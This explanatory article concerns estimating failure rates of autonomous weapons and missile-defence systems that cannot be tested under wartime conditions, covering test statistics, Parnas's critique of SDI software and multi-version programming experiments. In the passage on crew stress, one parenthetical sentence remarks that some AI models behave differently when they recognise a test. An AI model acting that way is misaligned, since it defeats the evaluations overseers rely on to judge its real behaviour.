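# Estimating failure rates of autonomous systems that cannot be tested under real adversarial conditions

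## What is a failure rate, and what counts as a failure?

A failure rate measures how often a system fails to do its job. Engineers express it either as the probability of failure each time the system has to act, or as the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For a lift or a cash machine, they can count failures in daily use. Autonomous weapons and warning systems have no such record before they enter service, because they are built for war or crisis and nobody can recreate those conditions in a test. The people who decide whether to field them have to rely on tests with, at best, a simulated enemy.

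### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further action by an operator. In an operator-supervised autonomous system, a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the system proceeds if that person does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

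A weapon's category depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator only supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final call on each target. The drone therefore has different failure rates with and without that human check, and tests that include the check are weak evidence about the drone on its own.

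### An invented air-defence battery

The following sections use the example of an automated air-defence battery. The battery and its numbers are invented. It guards an area that civil and friendly aircraft also cross. Its radar builds a track for each aircraft, which is a running record of position, height and speed, and its software classifies the track as hostile or non-hostile. If the software classifies a track as hostile, the battery fires unless its operator intervenes.

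- In tests, the battery classified 3,000 tracks of non-hostile aircraft and fired on none of them.
- In a coming campaign, it will meet 10,000 non-hostile tracks.
- The test team jammed the aircraft's identification signals, the coded radio replies by which friendly and civil aircraft make themselves known, on only 30 of the 3,000 test tracks.

Each track is a demand: one occasion on which the system must decide or act.

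### Counting failures

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), a guide to the statistics of software testing, defines a failure as a departure of the program's output from its requirements. A correct answer that arrives too late is also a failure. The guide distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from a fault, the defect in the program that causes it. One fault can cause many failures. The guide also sorts failures into severity classes.

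The two most important classes of failure for a weapon are unintended engagements and missed engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against something that the commander or operator did not intend to hit. The term comes from the Department of Defense directive, whose definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage. A missed engagement is a failure to act against a real attacker. The directive defines failure broadly enough to cover the effects of enemy jamming and decoys, so if an opponent tricks the battery into firing on an airliner, that counts as a failure of the battery.

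The battery's failure rate is easiest to state per demand. If the battery fires on a non-hostile track with probability *p*, it will make an average of *np* unintended engagements over *n* such tracks. A rate per hour is better for a warning system that runs day and night. Musa and Ackerman treat failures as arriving at a constant average rate λ as long as neither the software nor its use changes. The expected number of failures in *t* hours is λ*t*, and the probability of no failure in that time is e^(−λ*t*). A program with a 99.5% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure has a rate of about five failures per million hours.

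The hourly failure rate is the failure rate per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour. Suppose a battery wrongly fires on one in 10,000 non-hostile tracks. At a quiet site with two such tracks an hour, it would average one unintended engagement every 5,000 hours. Near a busy air corridor with fifty an hour, it would average one every 200 hours. The hourly rate is twenty-five times higher, although the battery is no worse at its task. An hourly rate from a quiet peacetime site therefore cannot be applied to a campaign without adjustment.

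How low the rate has to be depends on the harm. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, RIT's *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, reproduce a set of targets from Musa:

| Harm from one failure | Target rate per hour | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds of deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 114,000 years |
| One or two deaths | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
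| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks |

These are goals for designers, not rates that anyone has measured. Shooting down a full airliner would belong in the top row.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the battery's software scores each track for how hostile it looks, and the battery fires on any track whose score passes a threshold. A fast, low aircraft that heads for the defended area and sends no identification reply scores high. But the scores of hostile and non-hostile aircraft overlap. A damaged friendly fighter returning home with a dead transponder may score higher than a cruise missile that follows a civil air route. If the designers raise the threshold, the battery spares more friendly fighters but lets more missiles through, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

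Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate at different thresholds. For the battery, these rates are the shares of attackers and of non-hostile aircraft that it engages. Changing the threshold only moves the battery along its curve. To reduce both errors together, the designers need to separate the two groups more reliably, for example with a better sensor, a better classifier or more time to watch each track.

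A single figure for "reliability" or "accuracy" hides all this. Take a separate set of 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are attackers, and two settings of one battery:

| Setting | Attackers engaged (of 10) | Non-hostile aircraft engaged (of 990) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High threshold | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Low threshold | 10 | 10 | 99% |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines accuracy as the share of all classifications that are correct. By this definition, the high and low settings are both 99% accurate. Yet the high setting is useless as a defence, while the low setting stops every attacker but also shoots at ten aircraft it should have left alone.

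The manual also requires test strategies to include measures such as precision and recall, which do tell the settings apart. Recall is the share of real attackers that the battery engages: 0% at the high setting and 100% at the low one. Precision is the share of its engagements that were against real attackers, which is 50% at the low setting. (At the high setting there are no engagements to take a share of.)

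Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common attackers are. If they made up one track in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the same battery at the low setting would still fire on about one non-hostile aircraft in 100, but its precision would fall from 50% to about 9%. It is safer to keep unintended engagements per non-hostile track and missed engagements per attacker as two separate failure rates.

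The running example supplies evidence about only one of those rates. Zero engagements in 3,000 non-hostile tracks is a good record, but a battery that could not fire would have matched it. The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as avoiding risk "by never engaging targets".

### What the tests are tests of

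Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the real task. The battery could pass verification and fail validation. For example, its specification might say to treat any aircraft that doesn't send an identification reply as hostile. Software that followed this rule would meet the specification but endanger a friendly pilot whose transponder was broken.

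Early tests often cover only components, or software running on stored data. An operational test is a trial of the complete system, with its ordinary users, under conditions as close to real use as the testers can arrange. It may include a red team, which is a group of people or programs that play the opponent and look for ways to make the system fail.

A system's operational profile is the mix of conditions it will meet in real use and how often each occurs. The test profile describes the same things for a test programme. In Musa and Ackerman's procedure, testers choose cases in proportion to the operational profile. If they draw cases strictly at random from that profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field.

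The test profile can differ from the operational profile without ruining the estimate, provided that the testers know how they differ. To save time, testers may leave out repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, which makes failures more frequent in testing than in use. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, this doubles the failure rate, so they halve the measured figure to predict the rate in operation. This correction needs a known operational profile. A bank can get one by logging what customers do at its cash machines. The battery's owners can estimate civil traffic fairly well, but the enemy partly determines how often the identification signals will fail.

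### Three sources of doubt

A battery that wrongly fires on one in 5,000 non-hostile tracks would often get through 3,000 tests without a failure, just by chance. Statisticians can quantify this uncertainty with an upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. More tests of the same kind lower the bound.

**Conditions.** Running more tests of the same kind does much less to address differences between testing and use. The battery met jammed identification signals on 30 of its 3,000 test tracks. If the enemy jams those signals throughout the campaign, only those 30 tracks are directly relevant, because the other 2,970 describe a situation that the battery will seldom be in. Briand (2010), in course slides on software reliability, explains that reliability is defined for a specified environment, so a claim about reliability in the field requires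 tests in similar conditions.

Jamming is also only one of many conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and the possible actions of an adversary, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. It warns that testers who use only ideal conditions or simple baseline scenarios will overestimate what a system can do. The Department of Defense manual's example criteria for adequate testing include a measure of how closely the test data represent the actual operational environment. This measure is sensible, but for a war that has not yet happened, part of the comparison has to rest on a forecast.

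Every estimate also relies on assumptions about how failures arise, and those assumptions can be wrong even when the data are good. Musa and Ackerman analyze a program that failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time while it was being repaired. They estimate that by the end it was failing 0.85 times per hour, with 95% limits of 0.47 and 1.47. These limits account for chance but not for the possibility that the underlying curve has the wrong shape. That curve assumes that each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount on average. Musa and Ackerman also describe a curve in which each repair helps less than the one before. The rate then falls more slowly in the long run, so an analyst using this curve on the same 98 failures would predict a longer wait for a very low rate. The Department of Defense guidebook also warns about unsuitable models and violated assumptions, and adds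 that most models of this type do not account for changes in the environment.

The simplest model for the battery treats every non-hostile track as an independent trial with the same probability of failure, but neither the tests nor real use may fit that assumption. If the test team produced the 3,000 tracks by sending a few aircraft along the same routes repeatedly, they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Failures in use may also come in clusters. One wrong entry in the list of friendly identification codes could make a whole squadron look hostile on the same morning, and 3,000 clean results with a correct list would not reveal that risk.

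## Why can war and crisis not be reproduced in a test?

With more money and more time on the range, the invented battery's test team could jam identification signals on far more than 30 tracks. Other wartime conditions are harder to reproduce, and some cannot be reproduced on any budget.

### Methods the enemy keeps secret

Testers can only imitate threats they know about, and an enemy has good reason to hide its best methods until they matter. In the Second World War, Britain developed strips of metal-coated paper, code-named Window, that aircraft could drop to fill radar screens with false echoes. Commanders held Window back for more than a year, partly because they feared Germany would copy it. German engineers had discovered the same effect, and their leaders held it back for the same reason. British bombers first dropped the strips over Hamburg in July 1943, badly disrupting radar-guided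 guns and night fighters that had worked well until then.

Intelligence can narrow the gap, but somebody has to turn it into targets and computer models. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, has warned since 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than the United States builds targets and models to represent them. Its fiscal year 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, repeats the warning and recommends "parametric" threats, whose features testers can vary systematically instead of copying one known missile. The battery's testers could vary the strength and timing of the jamming this way, but they would still cover only the kinds of interference that somebody had thought of.

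### Jamming and live fire

Jamming also affects bystanders. In June 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned pilots that military tests near China Lake, California, could make GPS unreliable across much of the American south-west. It told pilots of one model of business jet to stay clear, because the interference might upset the aircraft's flight controls. Testers therefore jam in remote places, for limited periods, after clearing it with the civil authorities. Air traffic controllers rely on the same kind of radio reply that the testers need to jam, so the team has to test the battery somewhere else, with different traffic.

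Small American drones faced much heavier jamming in Ukraine than at home. In early 2022, after competitive trials, the US Army chose a drone from the California company Skydio for short-range reconnaissance. Skydio then sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Russian jamming had sent Skydio drones off course, and that the company's chief executive acknowledged the model had not done well at the front. The newspaper gave a similar account of most small drones from American start-ups, which it also described as expensive and hard to repair.

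According to a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, Ukrainian soldiers stopped using the Altius, the Anduril drone mentioned earlier, in 2024 because it crashed and missed targets. Anduril described failures as a normal part of rapid development. These accounts show that trials at home gave too favourable a picture, but not by how much.

Live-fire tests need empty space. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes an uncrewed combat aircraft firing an air-to-air missile in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, with none of the airliners or friendly aircraft that make target selection difficult. The Navy cannot launch missiles at a ship full of sailors, so it uses a remotely controlled test ship, which allows more realistic missile attacks but leaves out the crew. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended in 2026 that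 the Navy decide whether to maintain the capability this ship provides.

### Scale and density

Most missile-defence flight tests involve one target or a few. In December 2024, the first such test from Guam sent one interceptor against one medium-range missile. Eight months earlier, Iran had launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel in a single barrage. These figures come from Collins (2026), congressional testimony by the director of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops and tests US missile defences.

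Thirty aircraft at once are harder to handle than thirty aircraft one after another. The radar has to divide its time between them, and the operator has less time to check each decision. Debris from one interception can also hide the next target. DOT&E finds that US flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all covered too few realistic combinations of raid size, jamming, decoys and debris. If the battery's 3,000 tracks arrived a few at a time, they would be weak evidence of how it would perform when forty arrive together.

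### Crews and crises

An operational test can use the real crew. According to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*, soldiers of the unit that operates the US homeland missile defence launched the interceptor in a December 2023 test; however, they knew that no nuclear warhead was on its way.

Fear can change how people read accurate information. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing aircraft, while some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading of the data. A test could have shown that the display was accurate without revealing this problem.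 Trainers can exhaust a crew and overload it with work, but they can't make its members believe that they are about to die. (Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.)

A political crisis is even harder to stage, because a convincing imitation may alarm the other side. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A US intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack, but either way there is a limit to how realistic such an exercise can safely be. This leaves a serious gap in testing a warning system, because a crisis changes the signals it receives, as both sides move aircraft and disperse missiles, and how ready people are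 to believe an alarm.

### Two automated systems

Neither side can use the other's software to test how their systems would interact. When the US was planning a space-based missile defence in the 1980s, *SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found no serious study of what would happen if both superpowers had comparable defences in space. It warned that such a situation could give a strong advantage to whichever side attacked the other's defences first.

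The best-documented example of automated systems disrupting each other comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that high-frequency traders had exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth while the price fell. Testing one firm's program alone would not have revealed this, because each program was reacting to the output of the others. The exchange stopped the slide with an automatic five-second pause in trading, but two opposing armed forces have no authority above them that could pause both sides.

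### Parnas's case against missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons against thousands of objects within minutes. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the programme on computing but resigned on 28 June 1985.

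*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains the decision in eight short essays. Parnas did not object to weapons research in general. He starts from the point that software differs from most other engineering products because a small change in input can produce a completely different output. A bridge normally bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so a test at one load is informative about nearby loads. Large programs also have far too many possible states to test them all.

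He then turns to the problems of missile defence:

- Programmers have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, for instance when they decide which signals to filter out as noise. The enemy can change those features on the day of battle.
- The attacker will try to disable sensors, computers and communication links, and nobody can predict which of them will still work.
- Nobody can test the whole system under realistic conditions before its first use. Aircraft software goes through flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and faults still turn up in combat.
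- Programmers normally repair military software in the field. Parnas recalls debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear missile attack would be over before anyone could make such repairs.

Parnas concludes that nobody could ever justifiably trust the system. This claim is weaker than saying the system would fail, and easier to defend. The system might work perfectly the first time, but he argues that its owners would have had no good grounds for expecting it to.

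### The replies

Some of his fellow panel members thought he had given up too soon. They argued that the panel existed to explore problems and try to solve them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

The panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, gave its fuller answer in a report later that year. It agreed that battle-management software was the programme's central problem. But it blamed the practice of designing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards, and proposed choosing an architecture that would keep the software manageable. It preferred a decentralised design, in which many battle stations would work largely on their own, with only loose coordination. If one failed, the rest could carry on. Testers could also test one station, or a small group, and infer how the whole system would perform.

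That inference depends on the stations failing independently. Suppose three batteries each get a chance to stop the same missile, and each misses one missile in ten. If their misses are independent, one missile in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy has a decoy that defeats the software they share. If the enemy has it, every missile gets through, so the overall average rises to about 51 in 1,000. This is called a common-cause failure, because one cause makes many copies fail together. Tests of a single battery would not reveal it unless the testers happened to use the right decoy. Decentralisation protects well against broken links and damaged computers, but much less against a mistaken assumption that every station shares.

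Officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative also argued that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the United States had fielded the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis defence system without testing either completely. Component tests and simulation would have to substitute for complete tests. A later section covers how far simulation can yield a failure rate.

The Office of Technology Assessment's view was closer to Parnas's. It judged that there was a significant probability, meaning one large enough to take seriously, of "catastrophic failure" the first time the system fought a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. It noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and much modification. It also thought that the software might not even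 pass the more realistic peacetime tests. Parnas sat on the advisory panel for this study, but so did Charles Seitz, one of the colleagues who had publicly disagreed with him, and the agency took sole responsibility for its conclusions. The agency's summary gives no figure for the probability of catastrophic failure, so this is an expert judgement and not an estimated failure rate.

### How the argument has aged

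Parnas overstated his case when he wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. The Minuteman missile looks like a counterexample, though not a very reassuring one, because nobody has ever fired one in war. Its long service shows that a government will field a system without a full test, but it doesn't show that the system would work.

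Aegis is a better reply to Parnas's argument. DOT&E reports that Aegis destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, so complex missile-defence software can work in battle. But Collins describes engineers analysing combat data and sending software updates to deployed ships, and repeated updates to THAAD, an Army missile-defence system. Success in several smaller raids, with time for repairs in between, does not refute Parnas's argument, which was about a single enormous attack that left no time for repairs.

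His complaints about programming methods are more dated. Programmers now have far better tools than in 1985, including software that can check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can rule out many faults, but the harder problem has always been describing the enemy's decoys correctly in the specification, and a proof cannot show that this has been done.

### The record of US homeland missile defence

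The United States eventually deployed a much smaller defence against long-range missiles. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" meant to collide with a warhead in space.

American Machinist (2023) reported that the December 2023 test was the programme's thirteenth successful interception. Public tallies differ slightly but count about twenty attempts since 1999, so roughly two in five failed. Three intercept tests in a row missed between 2010 and 2013, then all four from 2014 to 2023 succeeded. The engineers changed the interceptor between 1999 and 2023, so a single success rate for the whole period mixes different versions of the system.

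In the December 2023 test, one of these successes, the target was an intermediate-range missile, which has a shorter range than the intercontinental missiles the system is mainly meant to stop. According to the defence news site TWZ, a floating radar tracked the target from a "test support position", picked it out and sent the data to the fire-control system. Soldiers launched the interceptor from California, and its kill vehicle hit the target. The equipment and the collision were real, but the planners knew the target and had a radar in place to see it, whereas an attacker would choose the time, the route and the decoys.

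DOT&E writes that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. In fiscal 2025, a new radar tracked a real target, and the system then simulated the engagement. The agency launched no homeland interceptors that year.

Assessments of the system differ less than they seem to. DOT&E says that it has demonstrated the capability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, concluded that the system could not be expected to defend reliably against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. According to the American Institute of Physics' summary of that study, the system has been tested far less often than is usual for a deployed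 weapon, with uneven results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised missile defence, goes further in *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, saying that even "carefully scripted tests" have not shown the system to be reliable.

A system can demonstrate a capability by succeeding once or a few times, but its reliability is how often it succeeds. The record supports DOT&E's claim about capability but gives little basis for estimating a wartime failure rate.

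### Testing Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, raises many of these questions again on a larger scale. It would link existing and new sensors and weapons, possibly including interceptors in orbit. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon wants an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035.

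By August 2026 the Golden Dome programme had held two large tests, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the tests mainly checked command software and new links between sensors and weapons, over greater distances than in any earlier test. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that the tests showed the system would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed", and he called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the 2028 goal requires (Aerospace America, 2026). In November his deputy director said that the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors". The programme has released few details, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were.

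The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that 12 contractors have passed ground tests and that flight tests will begin in 2027. Competitors must later show that their interceptors work in space, and then with the rest of Golden Dome. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a ground-based replacement for the current homeland interceptor has passed two key tests after an 18-month delay over motor problems.

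Collins promises combined flight, ground and cyber tests at least once a quarter. The agency also plans to demonstrate a defence against hypersonic gliders in 2027 and to attempt an interception with a cheaper interceptor in 2028. This schedule is more demanding than past ones, and frequent tests should find more faults. But a CNN report carried by KRDO put the first integrated flight test, with many sensors and weapons engaging several targets, in the last quarter of 2028. If that date still holds, the test will come after the deadline for initial capability.

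The organisations that would judge the results have also lost resources. Militarnyi's *US Plans First Test of Golden Dome Missile Defense System in 2028* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had moved to cut DOT&E. In fiscal 2024 the Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a simulation of the entire missile-defence system, and DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

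### What realistic trials can add

Simulation can narrow some of these gaps. The best example of progress is the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated F-35 fighters against many simulated threats. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* says the simulator allowed realistic scenarios with dense threats that testers could not have staged in open air, and made adequate testing of the F-35 possible. DOT&E championed the project, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, simulation clearly lets testers include enemy jamming without disturbing airliners and repeat a large raid as often as they like.

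A simulation can only be as realistic as its model of the enemy, and DOT&E says such models need checking against live data. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which could include shared models of enemy threats. Common tools would save work and make results easier to compare, but one mistake in a shared model could skew results in many programmes at once.

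Large exercises supply some of what a simulator lacks. In May 2025, NATO forces held live-fire exercises in which two Aegis destroyers engaged ballistic missile targets while several countries practised joint command. These exercises involved real ships, crews and communication problems, but no real enemy.

Trials in Ukraine come closer to war because the jamming there is real. In 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body, invited foreign companies to send weapons for testing under combat conditions, and Skydio used repeated visits to Ukraine to develop a later drone that copes better with jamming. But the results reflect Russian methods at one time and place, and evaluators can't always get them. Patriot air-defence systems have been used in combat in Ukraine, yet DOT&E has no access to the US Army data it needs to assess their performance.

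| Condition | Can testers reproduce it? | Closest substitute | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained crew with finished equipment | Fully | Operational test | Nothing, as long as the crew and equipment match those in service |
| Known threats, a few at a time | Fully, if suitable targets exist | Flight tests against live targets | Nothing for that threat, but new threats need new targets |
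| Known kinds of jamming | Partly | Remote ranges; trials in Ukraine | Long periods of jamming amid normal civil traffic |
| Live fire | Partly | Desert ranges; remotely controlled ships | Bystanders and a crew in danger |
| Large, dense raids | Partly | Joint Simulation Environment; large exercises | Proof that the simulated enemy behaves like the real one |
| Stress on the crew | Partly | Fatigue, time pressure and overload in training | Fear of death |
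| Secret enemy methods | Not at all | Systematic variation of known threats | Methods nobody has thought of |
| Political crisis | Not at all | Command exercises and war games | Leaders who believe that an attack may be coming |
| Contact with the enemy's automated systems | Not at all | Simulation with a guessed opponent | The opponent's actual software and rules |

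## How much does a run of successful tests prove?

The battery fired on none of the 3,000 non-hostile tracks in its tests. Even if those tracks were a fair sample of those it will meet in the campaign, its failure rate could still be high enough to worry its commander.

### The rule of three

If the battery wrongly fires on a non-hostile track with probability *p*, it holds fire on one track with probability 1 − *p*, and on *n* independent tracks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

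(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the battery, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, it would make about 10 unintended engagements in a campaign with 10,000 non-hostile tracks. The true rate could be far lower, but even a battery that wrongly fires on one track in 5,000 has a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would then average two unintended engagements in the campaign.

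| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at 100 test tracks a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 82,000 years |

If the commander wants 95% confidence that the campaign will produce no more than one unintended engagement on average, the test team needs about 30,000 clean tracks, three times as many as the campaign will contain. The same ratio applies to a campaign of any size.

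### What one failure does

Now suppose that the battery fired on one of the 3,000 tracks. The upper bound becomes the rate at which a result this good, with one failure or none, would have had a 5% chance. The equation gains a second term:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

Its solution is about 4.74/*n*, so a single failure raises the bound by more than half.

| Failures in 3,000 tracks | Unintended engagements in the campaign, at the observed rate | At the upper bound |
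| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 21 |

A team that plans from the start to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 tracks, instead of 3,000, to claim a bound of one in 1,000.

In practice, the engineers would look for the fault and repair it. They could not then discard the failure and count the other 2,999 tracks as successes for the repaired program, because those tracks tested the old one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failures.

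### What the formula assumes

The rule of three depends on the tests being independent. If the 3,000 tracks were really 300 sorties, each repeated ten times with changes that made no difference to the software, the bound would rise to 1%, or about 100 unintended engagements in the campaign.

The system must also stay the same, since every software update in service raises the same problem as a repair. The test profile must match the operational profile, and an enemy will try to prevent that. Finally, the testers must be able to recognise a failure. This is easy when a battery fires at an airliner, but harder when the software reaches the right decision through faulty reasoning that would produce a wrong one in other conditions.

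### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Civil aviation requires far lower failure rates than one in 1,000. The best-known requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is not excessive, because a single critical system failing at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

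NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so a single copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

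Even if engineers repair faults as they find them and project the improvement forward, testing can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli made such projections with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault that needed repair ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

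Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. The large faults appeared early, and the ratio of total testing time to the average time to the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Systems that seldom act and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time in Butler and Finelli's example falls to about 16 months. The battery's software might qualify. If each simulated track took a tenth of a second to process, 100 computers could process three billion tracks in about five weeks.

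In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the marking program overlooks some kind of error, three billion clean results will not justify claiming a failure rate of one in a billion.

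They also correct readers who took them to have set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Requirements have meanwhile become even harder to demonstrate. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands; twenty years later, by 2011, the figure for a proposed new British reactor was one in a billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate such low failure probabilities.

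### Can several versions of the software rescue the claim?

Engineers build very reliable hardware by duplicating ordinary parts, and they could try something similar with software. Suppose three teams write the battery's classification software separately, and the battery fires only if at least two of the three versions call a track hostile. If each version errs on one non-hostile track in 1,000, and they err independently, two or more will err together on only about three in a million. Testing that rate directly would take about a million clean tracks. If the errors are independent, testing each version on about 3,000 clean tracks would seem to be enough.

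This reasoning depends on the assumption of independence, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor, a task similar to the battery's. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases.

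The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if each program had failed independently at its own observed rate. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

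The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several of them.

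Supporters of the multi-version method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. It showed that the failures of different versions could be far from independent, but not that using several versions was useless. Other researchers' experiments also found that versions tend to fail together, but *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability over a single one.

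There is also a theoretical reason to expect shared failures. Some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on a track, the track is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate. For the battery, the difficult tracks might be damaged friendly aircraft flying low and fast without a transponder.

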